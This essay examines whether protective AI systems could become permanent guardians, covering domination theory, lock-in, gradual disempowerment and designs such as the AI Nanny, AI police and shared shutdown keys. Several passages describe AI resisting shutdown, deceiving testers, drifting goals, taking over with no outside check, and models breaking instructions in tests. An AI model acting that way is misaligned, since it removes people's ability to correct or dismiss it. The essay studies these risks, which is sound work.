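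### Automatic prevention of drunk driving

Rich's main example is a sensor that would stop any car from starting if the driver was drunk. The American government and carmakers have been developing such sensors for years, and in 2021 Congress told the road-safety regulator to write a rule requiring technology of this kind in new cars. The regulator missed its 2024 deadline.

Works in Progress' *How the war on drunk driving was won* reports that American drunk-driving deaths fell from around 28,000 in 1980 to 11,654 in 2020. Britain's fell from 1,450 to 220 over the same period. Neither country put locks in every car, so changes in law and attitudes can evidently achieve a lot, but the American total is still high. If universal locks had prevented 90 per cent of the American deaths in 2020, they would have saved about 10,500 people. Roughly three in five of those killed in such crashes are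 the drunk drivers themselves, so about 4,200 of the people saved would have been others, and Mill's principle could justify the locks for their sake alone.

The lock's mistakes would probably be an acceptable nuisance. Suppose American drivers start their cars 400 million times a day and the lock wrongly stops 1 start in 100,000. It would then wrongly block about 1.5 million starts a year, or 140 for each life saved. If each one wastes half an hour, saving a life takes about 70 hours of other people's time. A sensor that made a hundred times as many mistakes might still be justified by this comparison, but it would probably be abandoned, as the seat-belt device was.

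The usual objections to preventing crime are weaker for drunk driving than for most crimes. The car's sensor only has to measure alcohol, not work out anyone's intentions. Few people would drive drunk as a protest, and a drinker can still take a taxi home. Privacy is a bigger concern, since employers and insurers would want the readings, but the government could require the car to delete each one immediately.

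Mill thought the law could place special restrictions on a person already convicted of violence while drunk, and many courts order convicted drunk drivers to fit an alcohol ignition lock. Restricting only offenders avoids burdening everyone else, but it does nothing about drunk drivers the police have never caught. A 2011 review led by Randy Elder found that re-arrests for drunk driving typically fell by about two thirds while the locks were in place. After the locks were removed, drivers offended about as often as similar people who had never had one, which suggests that the locks had not changed their habits.

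Drivers might also rely on the lock instead of judging for themselves whether they are sober enough to drive. Rich notes that trying to commit a blocked crime no longer proves bad intentions, because a cautious person can try and let the machine stop her if necessary. A woman who has had three glasses of wine might once have called a taxi to be safe. With a lock, she may press the starter instead, and if she is just under the legal limit, she will drive home less safely than the taxi driver would have.

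Emergencies are the best reason for letting drivers override the lock. A father who has been drinking may need to get a badly injured child to hospital from a remote farm. Rich warns that people will abuse any exception, but an override could limit the car's speed, turn on its hazard lights and alert the police. The father could use it and explain himself to a court later, while most drunk drivers would not want to alert the police. Drunk driving would be possible again but very hard to get away with, and the driver would still have to decide whether breaking the law was justified.

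The same car could refuse to start for a driver who was exhausted or very angry, since either can be dangerous. Legislators have set a limit for alcohol but not for anger, so unless they set one first, the engineers who chose the threshold would be deciding who may drive.

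## Living under a benevolent protector

An AI system that never made a mistake or abused its position would still have power over everyone it protected. Having this power is different from interfering with particular acts, since a person could live under the system all her life without it ever stopping her. Long before computers, political writers asked whether such power is a harm in itself, usually when discussing kings, masters and experts.

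### Rulers who keep people in childhood

In the 1840 volume of *Democracy in America*, the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville predicted that democratic nations would be ruled by guardians rather than tyrants. Roman emperors could take a man's property or his life, but they did this to few people and left most of daily life alone. Democratic rule would be milder but would affect everybody. The government would keep people safe, supply their needs and manage their main concerns. It would seldom force people to act, but would constantly restrain them through many small, detailed rules.

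Tocqueville compared this power to a parent's, but one that would keep citizens in "perpetual childhood" instead of preparing them for adulthood. Citizens might elect it and console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. He thought an elected guardian far better than an unaccountable one, but he doubted that elections would work for long, because people who never manage their own small affairs lose the habit of deciding and then choose their rulers badly. He was therefore inclined to think freedom more necessary in small things than in great ones.

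Welfare states give some evidence against this prediction about character. The Danish government provides health care, childcare and pensions, and more than four in five Danish voters still turn out at general elections. But a pension leaves people to decide how to live, whereas a system that chose their routes, meals and hobbies would be much closer to what Tocqueville had in mind. Experiments on deskilling don't settle the question either, because they test particular skills, such as reading a scan, rather than political judgement.

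Tocqueville's remedies were a free press, independent courts, private associations and local bodies of citizens. He valued courts because they must listen to anyone who complains, however humble. But people can only complain about interference they know of, so the courts would hear no complaints about a machine that interfered without anyone noticing.

### Whether a wiser guardian should rule

The political scientist Dahl (1989) devoted two chapters of *Democracy and its critics* to guardianship and returned to it in *On Democracy*. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, he says guardians would need moral knowledge, knowledge of how to achieve the public good, and the will to pursue it.

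Dahl concedes that defenders of guardianship have a good argument. Patients rely on doctors and passengers on pilots, even when their lives are at stake. Parents decide for children who can't yet judge their own interests, and adults often misjudge theirs and regret it. If people sensibly trust experts with such important matters, it seems odd to let amateurs govern.

His objections to human guardians fare differently against one that really is wiser than people and can't be corrupted.

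| Dahl's objection | Against a wiser, incorruptible guardian |
|---|---|
| Taking an expert's advice is different from giving the expert the final say | Still holds |
| A government can enforce its decisions with prison or even death, unlike a doctor | Still holds |
| Governing requires moral judgements and trade-offs, which aren't scientific | Weaker, since the guardian might be better at these too |
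| Power tends to corrupt | Fails, because the example rules it out |
| Nobody has explained how to choose guardians or remove bad ones | Partly holds, since people must still find out whether the guardian is good |

The last objection is serious. The guardian in a thought experiment can be wise and good by assumption, but people deciding whether to hand power to a real one would have to find out whether it is, and a guardian capable of ruling them might also be able to deceive them. If they trusted it wrongly, they would need a way to remove it.

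Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, attributes to Dahl a related argument that only the people themselves can decide who counts as an elite. Shaveko rejects this argument and questions whether universal suffrage is morally justified, on the grounds that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others. The philosopher David Estlund has a good reply to arguments of this kind: someone can be right without being entitled to be the boss, just as a passenger who drives better than the car's owner still can't take the wheel without asking.

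The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two practical benefits that people commonly claim for democracy: it produces fairly good laws, and it improves the character of citizens who take part. A wiser guardian would remove most of democracy's advantage in lawmaking. The benefit to character might survive, though a guardian that cared about character could also provide it by leaving people some decisions for practice. In *Justificacion de la democracia*, Dahl bases the case for democracy on people's equal worth and their personal autonomy. Guardians can accept equal worth, but they can't easily accept that adults are entitled to govern themselves even when somebody else would do it better.

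### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom explains what could be wrong with living under a guardian who never does any harm. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit says that a slave isn't free even if a kind master lets him go where he likes, marry whom he likes and keep what he earns, because the master could change his mind tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. The slave would be free if freedom meant only that nobody stops people from doing what they want.

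Pettit calls this condition *domination*. A master dominates a slave to the extent that he has

1. the capacity to interfere
2. on an arbitrary basis
3. in certain choices that the slave is in a position to make.

Interference is arbitrary in this sense if nothing forces the master to respect the slave's interests as the slave himself sees them, so even kind interference can be arbitrary. A kind master dominates his slave even if he never interferes. A tax does interfere with citizens, but it does not dominate them if they can challenge and repeal it.

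Domination also changes how people behave. A slave has to watch his master's moods, flatter him and avoid plans that might annoy him. Pettit suggests an "eyeball test", by which free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think that an ordinary idea of freedom can explain all this if it counts how probable interference is. If the master has a 1 in 100 chance of turning cruel each year, the slave's chance of getting through 40 years without cruelty is only

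0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67 per cent

The risk that his master will interfere already makes the slave less free than his neighbours, so it may be unnecessary to claim that power alone takes away freedom. The two accounts disagree most clearly about a master who is certain never to interfere. On Pettit's account the slave is still unfree, while on the other he may have lost no freedom. A perfectly reliable friendly AI would be like such a master. People's feelings about slavery are a poor guide to this case, because no human master's kindness has ever been certain.

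### Why a friendly AI might still be a master

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky remarked that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. His argument, drawn from Pettit, goes roughly like this:

1. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
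2. Anything that can interfere in their choices at its own discretion dominates them, even if it never does so.
3. Power escapes this description only if the people under it can challenge its use and, in the last resort, overthrow it.
4. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices, and they could not overthrow it.
5. Making it friendly changes what it wants to do, but not what it could do if it wanted.
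6. So even a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree.

Sparrow takes the fourth premise from Bostrom and others who expect a superintelligence to outwit any attempt to limit its power. He has no firm opinion on whether anyone will build one. But he thinks that if there is a real risk of this, concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop the research that might lead to it. He accepts that people might, in some circumstances, be wise to become an AI's pets, as long as they see this as a threat and not a promise.

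Sparrow argues that even a superintelligence that asked people what they wanted and carried out their decisions, as a civil service does, could stop asking whenever it chose. Designers might instead build it so that it never wanted to act against people, a case that he admits stretches Pettit's idea of freedom to its limits. Sparrow thinks people would be free only if the machine *could not* want to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could guarantee this. A machine with fixed motives might also have a fixed idea of people's interests that they came to disagree with.

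The second premise may be too strong. A modern army could overthrow the government it serves, so the premise seems to imply that citizens of almost every country with an army are unfree. A defender of Pettit can reply that a coup needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers, many with friends and relatives among the people they would have to shoot. This is a good reply, but it makes freedom depend partly on how hard it would be to misuse power. Pettit does accept that domination comes in degrees. A single superintelligence would be worse than an army in this respect, because it might not need anyone's cooperation.

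### The comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally well to God. A perfectly good God could interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. God might listen to prayers but wouldn't have to. If Sparrow is right, people who value freedom should hope that God doesn't exist. But many people, including some unbelievers, hope that God does exist.

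Luck also questions Sparrow's suggestion that a machine unable to want certain things might not be a genuine agent. Most people can't bring themselves to want to torture a child, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents.

Luck doesn't deny that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he thinks they should want *optimal freedom* rather than as much freedom as possible. Optimal freedom is as much freedom as people can have while leaving something able to interfere when that is right. Suppose that humanity becomes rich and decadent, grows afraid of the rest of the galaxy and decides to attack every civilisation that might one day threaten it. A machine that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, while a machine that could act against them would stop it. Luck thinks the second machine is clearly better.

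The comparison with God won't persuade everyone. The philosopher Thomas Nagel has written that he hopes there is no God, and he could accept Sparrow's conclusion about both God and the machine. The two cases also differ because God is good by definition in the version Luck uses, while engineers would have to make a machine good and then find out whether they had succeeded.

Luck's galaxy example involves an attack on others, which Mill's harm principle would also let someone prevent, so it supports less power than his argument needs. It gives no reason to want a machine that could, for a woman's own good, forbid her to climb.

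Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents have to dominate their children to some extent to give them proper care and intimacy, but should do so as little as possible. He admits that adults are less vulnerable than children. Tocqueville's remark about parents suggests another difference, which is that children grow up and leave, while people might never outgrow a superintelligence.

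Sparrow and Luck disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think a friendly superintelligence would reduce people's freedom, and Luck isn't confident that it would be the right kind of agent to have such power. They differ on whether the loss could be worth accepting. Sparrow says the benefits would have to be spectacular. Preventing most early deaths might well meet that standard. If injuries kept killing millions of people a year, it would be hard to tell the victims' families that freedom from a power nobody had ever misused was worth more.

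### Putting humanity under a conservatorship

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) thinks no benefit could make up for the loss of autonomy. He imagines an AI that makes better decisions than people do in every part of life and always acts in their interests. People would have to choose between obeying it and deciding for themselves, with worse results. In his example, a car designed to prevent harm will not take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining.

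Krook's model is *conservatorship*, in which an American court finds a person incapable of managing her affairs and gives control of them to someone else. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, mostly under her father's control, while she performed on world tours. Krook expects an AI to place all humans in the same position for their own good.

Krook relies on four assumptions: that people are autonomous and nothing can compensate them for losing their autonomy, that AI will become smarter than people, that people will hand over more and more decisions to it, and that institutions will come to prefer its decisions to human ones. He supports the first with the example of the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South claimed that their slaves were happy, and the former slave Frederick Douglass answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Krook concludes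 that people without freedom can't be truly happy.

Douglass's testimony refutes the slave owners, but it is weak evidence about people whom a machine would feed, heal and treat gently. Krook would do better to argue that slavery is wrong even if the slave is happy, which doesn't require him to know how people would feel. Even that wouldn't prove that no benefit could outweigh a loss of autonomy, since people give up some autonomy whenever they enter a hospital or join an army.

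The third assumption also blurs Dahl's distinction between advice and authority. A woman who follows her doctor's advice for forty years hasn't lost her autonomy if she could have refused it at any time. The fourth assumption partly addresses this problem. If insurers, employers and courts penalised anyone who ignored the machine, she could still refuse, but few people would accept the penalties.

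Britney Spears got out of her conservatorship because she could tell a court in public that she wanted her life back, and a judge had the authority to end it. If an AI put all of humanity under a conservatorship, there might be no judge independent of the AI who could end it.

### A protector that people can dismiss

Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to a protector that people can control. Suppose a town uses an AI system to stop cars from entering icy roads. It tells each driver the reason, and a driver who objects can speak to an official within ten minutes. The council can change the rules, and voters can replace the council or end the contract. On Pettit's account, this system doesn't dominate the drivers, even if it stops hundreds of them every winter. Domination on his account depends on whether people can control the system, not on how often it intervenes, so a superintelligence that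 nobody could dismiss would dominate everyone even if it had never stopped anyone.

The result depends on whether these powers work in practice. Appeals are affordable even on a large scale. If a national system blocked a million acts a day, people appealed against 1 per cent of them, and each appeal took half an hour, the country would need about 625 officials working eight hours a day. But a government might save money by letting the same AI system decide the appeals. If it rejected them all, nobody could tell whether its original decisions had all been right or it was rejecting appeals regardless of their merit. Inspectors could find out by secretly adding appeals against decisions that independent experts agreed were wrong, and counting how many of those decisions the system overturned.

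**Depending on the protector.** The power to dismiss the system is of little use if people can't live without it. In a country that had lost the skills to protect itself and built on its flood plains, even a month without protection could be a disaster. Its parliament might keep the legal right to switch the system off but never dare to use it. A second, independent system would make that right easier to use, because parliament could change protectors without leaving the country unprotected. Withdrawing the system gradually would also help, by giving people time to relearn what they had forgotten.

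If only the company that owns a protective system can turn it off, everyone else is at its mercy. Giving voters that power is better, but it can leave minorities unprotected. If 50,000 people in a country of 50 million climb mountains, for example, the majority who never climb might happily keep a ban on climbing. The philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that this is a problem for Pettit's whole theory, since any group large enough to restrain a government is also large enough to oppress a minority. Courts and constitutional rights reduce the danger, but only as long as enough people respect them. Pettit wants every part of society to be able to challenge how the state uses its power, so a single national vote every four years wouldn't satisfy him.

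On Sparrow's view, people would control a superintelligence that could easily resist being shut down only with its permission, even if it obeyed every shutdown order. A successful shutdown drill would show only that the machine hadn't resisted that time. Human control would be secure only if the machine were too weak to resist or incapable of wanting to. But a weak machine might not be able to cure ageing or prevent wars, and nobody yet knows how to check that a superintelligence is incapable of wanting to resist. The argument therefore applies only weakly to pool cameras and breath-test locks, which people can unplug, and much more strongly to the machines that near-complete prevention would probably require.

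## How machine guardianship could become permanent, and designs meant to prevent it

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs that is very unlikely to change once reached. A protective system would be locked in if it continued regardless of what people chose. It could also last for centuries without lock-in if every generation kept choosing it, as people keep choosing clean water. Without lock-in, people can drop a protection and later restore it. Calgary, in Canada, stopped adding fluoride to its water in 2011. Researchers later found more tooth decay among its children than among those in Edmonton, which had kept fluoride, and in 2021 Calgary's voters chose to bring it back.

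While people are content with a guardian system, no one can tell from outside whether they could stop it, because it keeps running either way. Only an attempt to stop it would show whether they can.

A guardianship could end if the people under it switched it off or rebelled, if its goals drifted, or if an outside power overthrew it. If each of these four events had a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, the guardianship would last about 25 years on average. If only one were still possible, the average would be 100 years, and if none were, the guardianship would never end. Keeping one working way to end it therefore matters a great deal, even after the others are gone.

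The route to permanence has five steps, which need not happen in this order:

1. Stopping the system costs lives.
2. Its mandate widens.
3. People lose the means to bargain or object.
4. Engineers find a way to keep its goals from changing.
5. No outside power remains.

### Stopping the system costs lives

If machines prevented 90 per cent of the roughly 1.2 million road deaths each year, they would save about 1.08 million lives a year, or 90,000 a month. Suspending them worldwide for a month to look for a hidden fault that might not exist would lead to about 90,000 more deaths, and a higher number if people had forgotten how to drive. The victims would be identifiable people with families.

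It could still be worth suspending the system for a month every ten years to check that the machines obeyed and that people could cope. This would lose less than 1 per cent of the 10.8 million lives saved in a decade, but few politicians would want to propose it. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) expect a similar problem with *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all kinds of mental work at least as well as people. They think reliance on AGI would make it ever harder to replace, even if it no longer served people, but they offer no measurements.

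Governments sometimes stop a protection that is saving lives. In March 2021 more than a dozen European countries paused AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine because of rare blood clots, although the disease was killing thousands of Europeans a day. Most resumed within weeks. Pausing was easier because they had other vaccines. A suspension can also be limited to one area. Stopping the road-safety system in a region with 1 per cent of the world's road deaths would cause about 900 additional deaths a month.

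Dependence on a guardian system becomes dangerous when the system has gone wrong and people are still too afraid to stop it. Serious harm from a shutdown does not by itself amount to lock-in, since turning off a city's clean water would also kill people.

### Its mandate widens

A system that is already everywhere is the easiest tool to use on the next problem. Cameras that keep cars from hitting children can also find stolen cars, and later cars with unpaid fines. Officials risk little by adding a task, but may be blamed for the next death if they remove one. A badly worded order can also expand a system's role all at once, as it does with Williamson's robots.

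In 2008 the council in Poole, England, followed a family for three weeks to find out whether they lived in a school's catchment area. It relied on a surveillance law better known for its use against terrorism and serious crime.

The same case shows that a mandate can shrink again. A tribunal ruled against the council in 2010, and Parliament then restricted councils' use of such surveillance to more serious offences and required a magistrate's approval. That happened because the family found out about the surveillance and had somewhere to complain. People under a protective system might not find out and might have nowhere to complain.

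### People lose the means to bargain or object

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states' dependence on their citizens may have done even more than elections to keep governments serving the public. States needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, which encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights. Workers could strike, and soldiers could refuse to shoot. If AI systems did the work, generated the tax revenue and policed the streets, a government could manage without anyone's cooperation. People might still vote, but they would have little to withhold if the government ignored the result.

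Machine guardianship could become permanent without any machine seizing power. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Companies that profit from AI can then use the money to influence laws and public opinion, so politics and culture may fail to check the economy.

Protection would make the shift to permanent machine guardianship pleasant. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime and better public services, whose security systems predict unrest as well as violence. People there might be very safe, but such a system "also eliminates the possibility of meaningful protest or revolution".

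Their historical evidence includes states that live on oil revenue, which tax their citizens lightly and can ignore them. But Norway is oil-rich and very democratic, probably because its democracy is older than its oil industry. Politicians also court pensioners because they vote, though most do no paid work and none serve as soldiers. Pensioners do, however, have working children who would object if the state abandoned them. So votes may still carry some influence when voters lack economic power, at least where democracy is long established. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a tail risk (unlikely but very bad) and thinks AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

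Governments could also lose the people able to check the machines. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper about the world around 2049, imagines that economists who can foresee large risks would quit institutions that constantly interrupt them with the latest crisis. Rebuilding that expertise would take money from urgent work, so an institution probably wouldn't do it.

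Anthropic has looked for early signs of disempowerment in how people use its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate 1.5 million conversations for their potential to lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. Severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Some users asked Claude to write entire messages to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged. Others called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

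Among conversations with user feedback, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unknown, and the increase may only reflect a change in who sent feedback. Users also rated the moderate or severe conversations higher than average.

The study is weak evidence about political power. It mostly measured what single conversations might lead to, not what happened afterwards. Two of its four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so it isn't an independent test of that theory. The ratings are its most relevant finding, because if people enjoy handing over their judgement, their approval of a guardian would be poor evidence that they were still choosing it.

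Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include only feedback that makes things worse, and show people sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects major conflict before or during the spread of advanced AI, because people act on what they think is coming, just as depositors may empty a sound bank because of a rumour.

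This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show who would win the conflict. A strike works only while someone needs the strikers to return to work. If the conflict turned violent, frightened people might ask for more protection.

### Its goals stop changing

Human regimes change partly because the people who run them die and their successors have other ideas. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove this source of change. An institution run by AI systems could store a detailed record of its goals and copy it exactly. If an old instruction became unclear, the institution could restart a stored copy of an AI system that had understood the instruction and ask it. Other systems could monitor the AI systems and reset any whose goals drifted. They conclude that such an institution, if backed by most of the world's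 economic and military power, could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Exact storage is the easy part. Take an institution with 11 copies of its goals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and suppose it repairs every copy that differs from the majority. It loses the goals only if at least six copies fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about

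462 × 0.001⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶

or once in roughly 2,000 trillion years. (There are 462 ways to pick six copies out of 11.) The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A single faulty update sent to all of them would ruin it.

Making a machine act on stored goals is much harder. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that unchangeable goals would hold in self-modifying systems at least as intelligent as people. The adaptable parts of such a system could work around the fixed parts, or the system could persuade or bribe somebody to change the fixed parts. He proposes *metagoals*, which are goals about how a system should revise its goals, but claims only that they would make sudden changes less likely. Another reason for doubt is that some current AI models have broken their instructions in tests.

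If a guardian's goals did drift, people might remain under its power while it pursued aims that nobody had chosen.

Goals that never changed could be just as bad. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) argues that even a well-meaning AI must be *corrigible*, or open to correction, because people's understanding of their needs and values has repeatedly changed. For example, a guardian that had preserved the values of most governments in 1800 would still permit slavery.

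### No outside power remains

Foreign armies have overthrown some rulers who couldn't be removed from within, as Vietnam's did to the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979. Other countries also give people something to compare their own government with, as East Germans could by watching West German television. A single guardian for the whole world would face no foreign army, and the people under it would have no other government to compare it with.

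The vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason to build a worldwide guardian, because a weapon that anyone could make would have to be stopped everywhere. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists developments that could set the course of the future for a very long time, including a global concentration of power, institutions enforced by AGI and the first immortal beings. He says he isn't very confident that they will happen.

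No government has ever ruled the world, and countries with nuclear weapons could resist one that tried. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting the other's guardian. But having rival guardians wouldn't guarantee people a way out of guardianship. The rivals might agree to leave each other alone, or even to help each other put down revolts.

### Designs against the five steps

Several designs try to provide protection without permanent rule. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each would block a step.

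| Design | Stopping costs lives | Mandate widens | People lose leverage | Goals stop changing | No outside power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny (a temporary ruler) | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| AI police (a network of narrow systems) | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Guardian against catastrophes only | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Expiry dates | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
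| Regions that opt out | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Several controllers | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The best-known design for a temporary guardian is the AI Nanny. Goertzel proposed it in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) as a way to gain time before the Singularity, a hypothetical runaway growth in machine intelligence, and developed it in a 2012 journal article. The Nanny would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge number of robots. It would be as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, which Goertzel considers only mildly superhuman. Its built-in goals could affect how permanent it became.

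| Built-in goal | Effect on permanence |
|---|---|
| Hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Ends the Nanny's rule, but doesn't return power to people |
| Avoid changing its goals or rapidly changing its intelligence | Limits its mandate, but preserves any mistakes |
| Help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Makes stopping it extremely costly |
| Prevent technologies that threaten its other goals | Could rule out a rival or an off switch |
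| Avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose if they knew | Protects majorities, if the Nanny judges their views correctly |
| Consider suggestions that it has misread its goals | Allows corrections that the Nanny accepts |

Goertzel compares the AI Nanny to a human nanny, who looks after children until they grow up and then leaves. But people under the AI Nanny might lose the skills they would need once it left. If they still aged, nobody living at the end of the 200 years would remember life before it.

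The 200-year deadline isn't firm either. Goertzel calls it somewhat arbitrary and suggests relaunching the Nanny for another couple of centuries if the hard problems remain unsolved. He answers only "Oops" to the possibility that somebody might find a fatal flaw soon after the launch, when nobody could undo it.

Goertzel responds to the worry that the Nanny would become a dictator by arguing that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no obvious reason to turn selfish. This is reasonable, but it doesn't address the risk that the Nanny faithfully pursues a goal that its makers described badly. Goertzel admits that the idea of a Nanny is odious, but thinks it may be necessary for the same reasons that government is.

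His 2024 paper casts doubt on the Nanny because he no longer expects fixed goals, or one AI system guarding another, to work at that level of intelligence. The paper is about systems that rewrite themselves freely, which the Nanny would not do, but a machine that intelligent could still persuade someone to change its goals.

### Whether a safe nanny is easier to build

According to LessWrong, Muehlhauser and Salamon object in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. The Nanny is supposed to give people time to solve *alignment*, the general problem of getting an AI system to do what people really want. But before launch, engineers would already have to make sure that the Nanny understood what counts as an involuntary death, applied that understanding in unforeseen situations, and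 didn't deceive its testers. Engineers who could do all that might not need the extra time.

Goertzel replies that the hardest problem is keeping a system's goals intact while it rebuilds itself into something vastly more intelligent, and that the Nanny would avoid this by staying roughly as it was. That removes one difficulty but leaves the others. The Nanny's makers would still have to get its goals right at the first attempt, because a machine that controlled the world's robots might prevent them from trying again.

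A weaker machine might be safer. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, suggest that there may be a middle range in which a guardian is clever enough to control dangerous research but simple enough for people to control. Nobody knows whether that range exists, and it may not if stopping dangerous AI research takes a machine that can outwit the best researchers.

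### AI police

Turchin and colleagues describe four levels of guardian, with Goertzel's Nanny as the most intelligent. The simplest is a surveillance system with little intelligence that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. The second is a large AI, built by an international project, that would rely more on a vast store of knowledge than on flexible thinking. They expect it to be fairly safe because it would be hard to improve and too big to escape onto the internet. The third is *AI police*, a network of systems, each good at a limited task, that together look for anyone building self-improving AI or other dangerous things.

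Because no single part of the network could run the world, engineers could replace a faulty part without having to defeat a superintelligence. The danger would come mainly from whoever gave the orders. A government that could watch everyone could find its opponents as easily as it found secret laboratories. It could then pass its power to chosen successors for a very long time, even if the software had no lasting goals. A fast-running digital copy of a human mind, put in charge as an "AI king", would not have to age or die. Turchin and colleagues mention this option but admit it is controversial.

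The mandate would also be hard to limit, since "other dangerous things" could include almost anything. Turchin and colleagues mention an argument that people will tend to turn tools into independent agents because agents are more efficient. If so, a narrow police system might gradually become a general one.

The network would have to cover the whole world. Turchin and colleagues think a world government is unlikely to form peacefully under present conditions, though a spectacular AI accident might persuade countries to give up some sovereignty. They suggest that most countries might join an AI Nanny peacefully and force the remaining "rogue states" to follow. From the first day, there would be no outside power to restrain AI police set up this way.

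### A guardian against catastrophes only

Other proposals keep the superintelligence but give it a narrower task. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a "gatekeeper", a superintelligent AI that interferes only as much as it must to prevent anyone from building another superintelligence. Turchin and colleagues report a similar idea from the researcher Daniel Dewey, in which a reactive AI lets people build other AI systems but intervenes if one starts to grow dangerously fast.

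A guardian like this would let people climb mountains, run their own economy and govern themselves in most matters, so they would keep more of their skills and bargaining power. People would also find it easier to consider suspending it. If it removed a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed a billion people, it would save a million lives a year on average, about as many as the road-safety system would. But suspending it for a month would most likely cause no deaths. The main risk is that an attacker would learn the suspension date and wait for it.

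Even a guardian limited to stopping catastrophes might have to interfere a lot. To prevent an engineered plague, it might first watch biology laboratories, then anyone who buys used laboratory equipment. A list of permitted actions would limit the guardian better than a general order to prevent disaster, but it might then fail to stop a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the list.

A gatekeeper would also be permanent by design, because its job would be to stop any machine that could replace it. People might accept this if the gatekeeper did nothing else, but they would still have no way to correct a mistake in its one task. On Pettit's account, they would also live under domination, however little it interfered.

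### Expiry dates

A system with an expiry date stops if nobody acts, so its supporters need a majority to renew it, instead of its opponents needing one to stop it. Each renewal is also a chance to remove tasks from the system and update its goals.

Laws with expiry dates have a mixed record. Sixteen surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until March 2020, when they lapsed because its members couldn't agree. Robert Peel brought back Britain's income tax in 1842 as a temporary measure. It still expires every year unless Parliament renews it, and Parliament always renews it.

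A system that saved 90,000 lives a month would be harder to let lapse than a surveillance power. If legislators voted on it every five years and had a 95 per cent chance of renewing it each time, it would last 100 years on average. At 99.9 per cent, the average would be 5,000 years. An expiry date gives people a regular opportunity to end the system, but it does not reduce the harm that ending it would cause.

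Expiry dates might work better if they were staggered across parts of the system. A vote on whether one city should go without automatic driving for a month is a much smaller decision than a vote on the whole country, and the month without it would show how much harm stopping does. But no expiry date restrains a system that can keep running after the date passes.

### Regions that opt out

A region that did without the system would preserve a power outside it, as well as drivers and doctors who could work unaided, and would give people somewhere to go. One small precedent is the Amish, a religious group in the United States, who have been able to opt out of the national pension system since 1965 on condition that they look after their own members.

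At the present world rate, injuries kill about 5,500 people a year in a region of 10 million. If machines prevented 90 per cent of such deaths elsewhere, a region of that size without the system would have about 5,000 avoidable deaths a year. Adults could accept that risk for themselves, but children born there couldn't. A fair arrangement would at least let the children leave when they grew up, and perhaps give them the system's protection until then.

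Regions couldn't opt out of every kind of protection. If a laboratory in one region could make a plague, everyone else would have a reason to inspect it. An opt-out could cover roads, medicine and dangerous sports while a worldwide guardian still watched for weapons. But a guardian with the right to inspect every region might also be able to abolish the opt-outs. A region would be outside the guardian's power only if it could defend itself, and its neighbours might reasonably fear that ability.

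### Several controllers

A society could also use several independent guardian systems instead of one. If several managed its roads, for example, it could suspend one for inspection while the others took over. Turchin and colleagues describe a version of this for AI in general, in which many systems together are more intelligent than any rogue system and can stop it from growing.

People could also divide the controls. For example, five governments could each hold a key to one worldwide system, and any two could suspend it. Anyone who wanted to keep it running against all opposition would then have to control at least four of the governments. If each government had an independent 1 per cent chance of falling under such control in a given year, the chance of at least four falling in the same year would be about 1 in 20 million.

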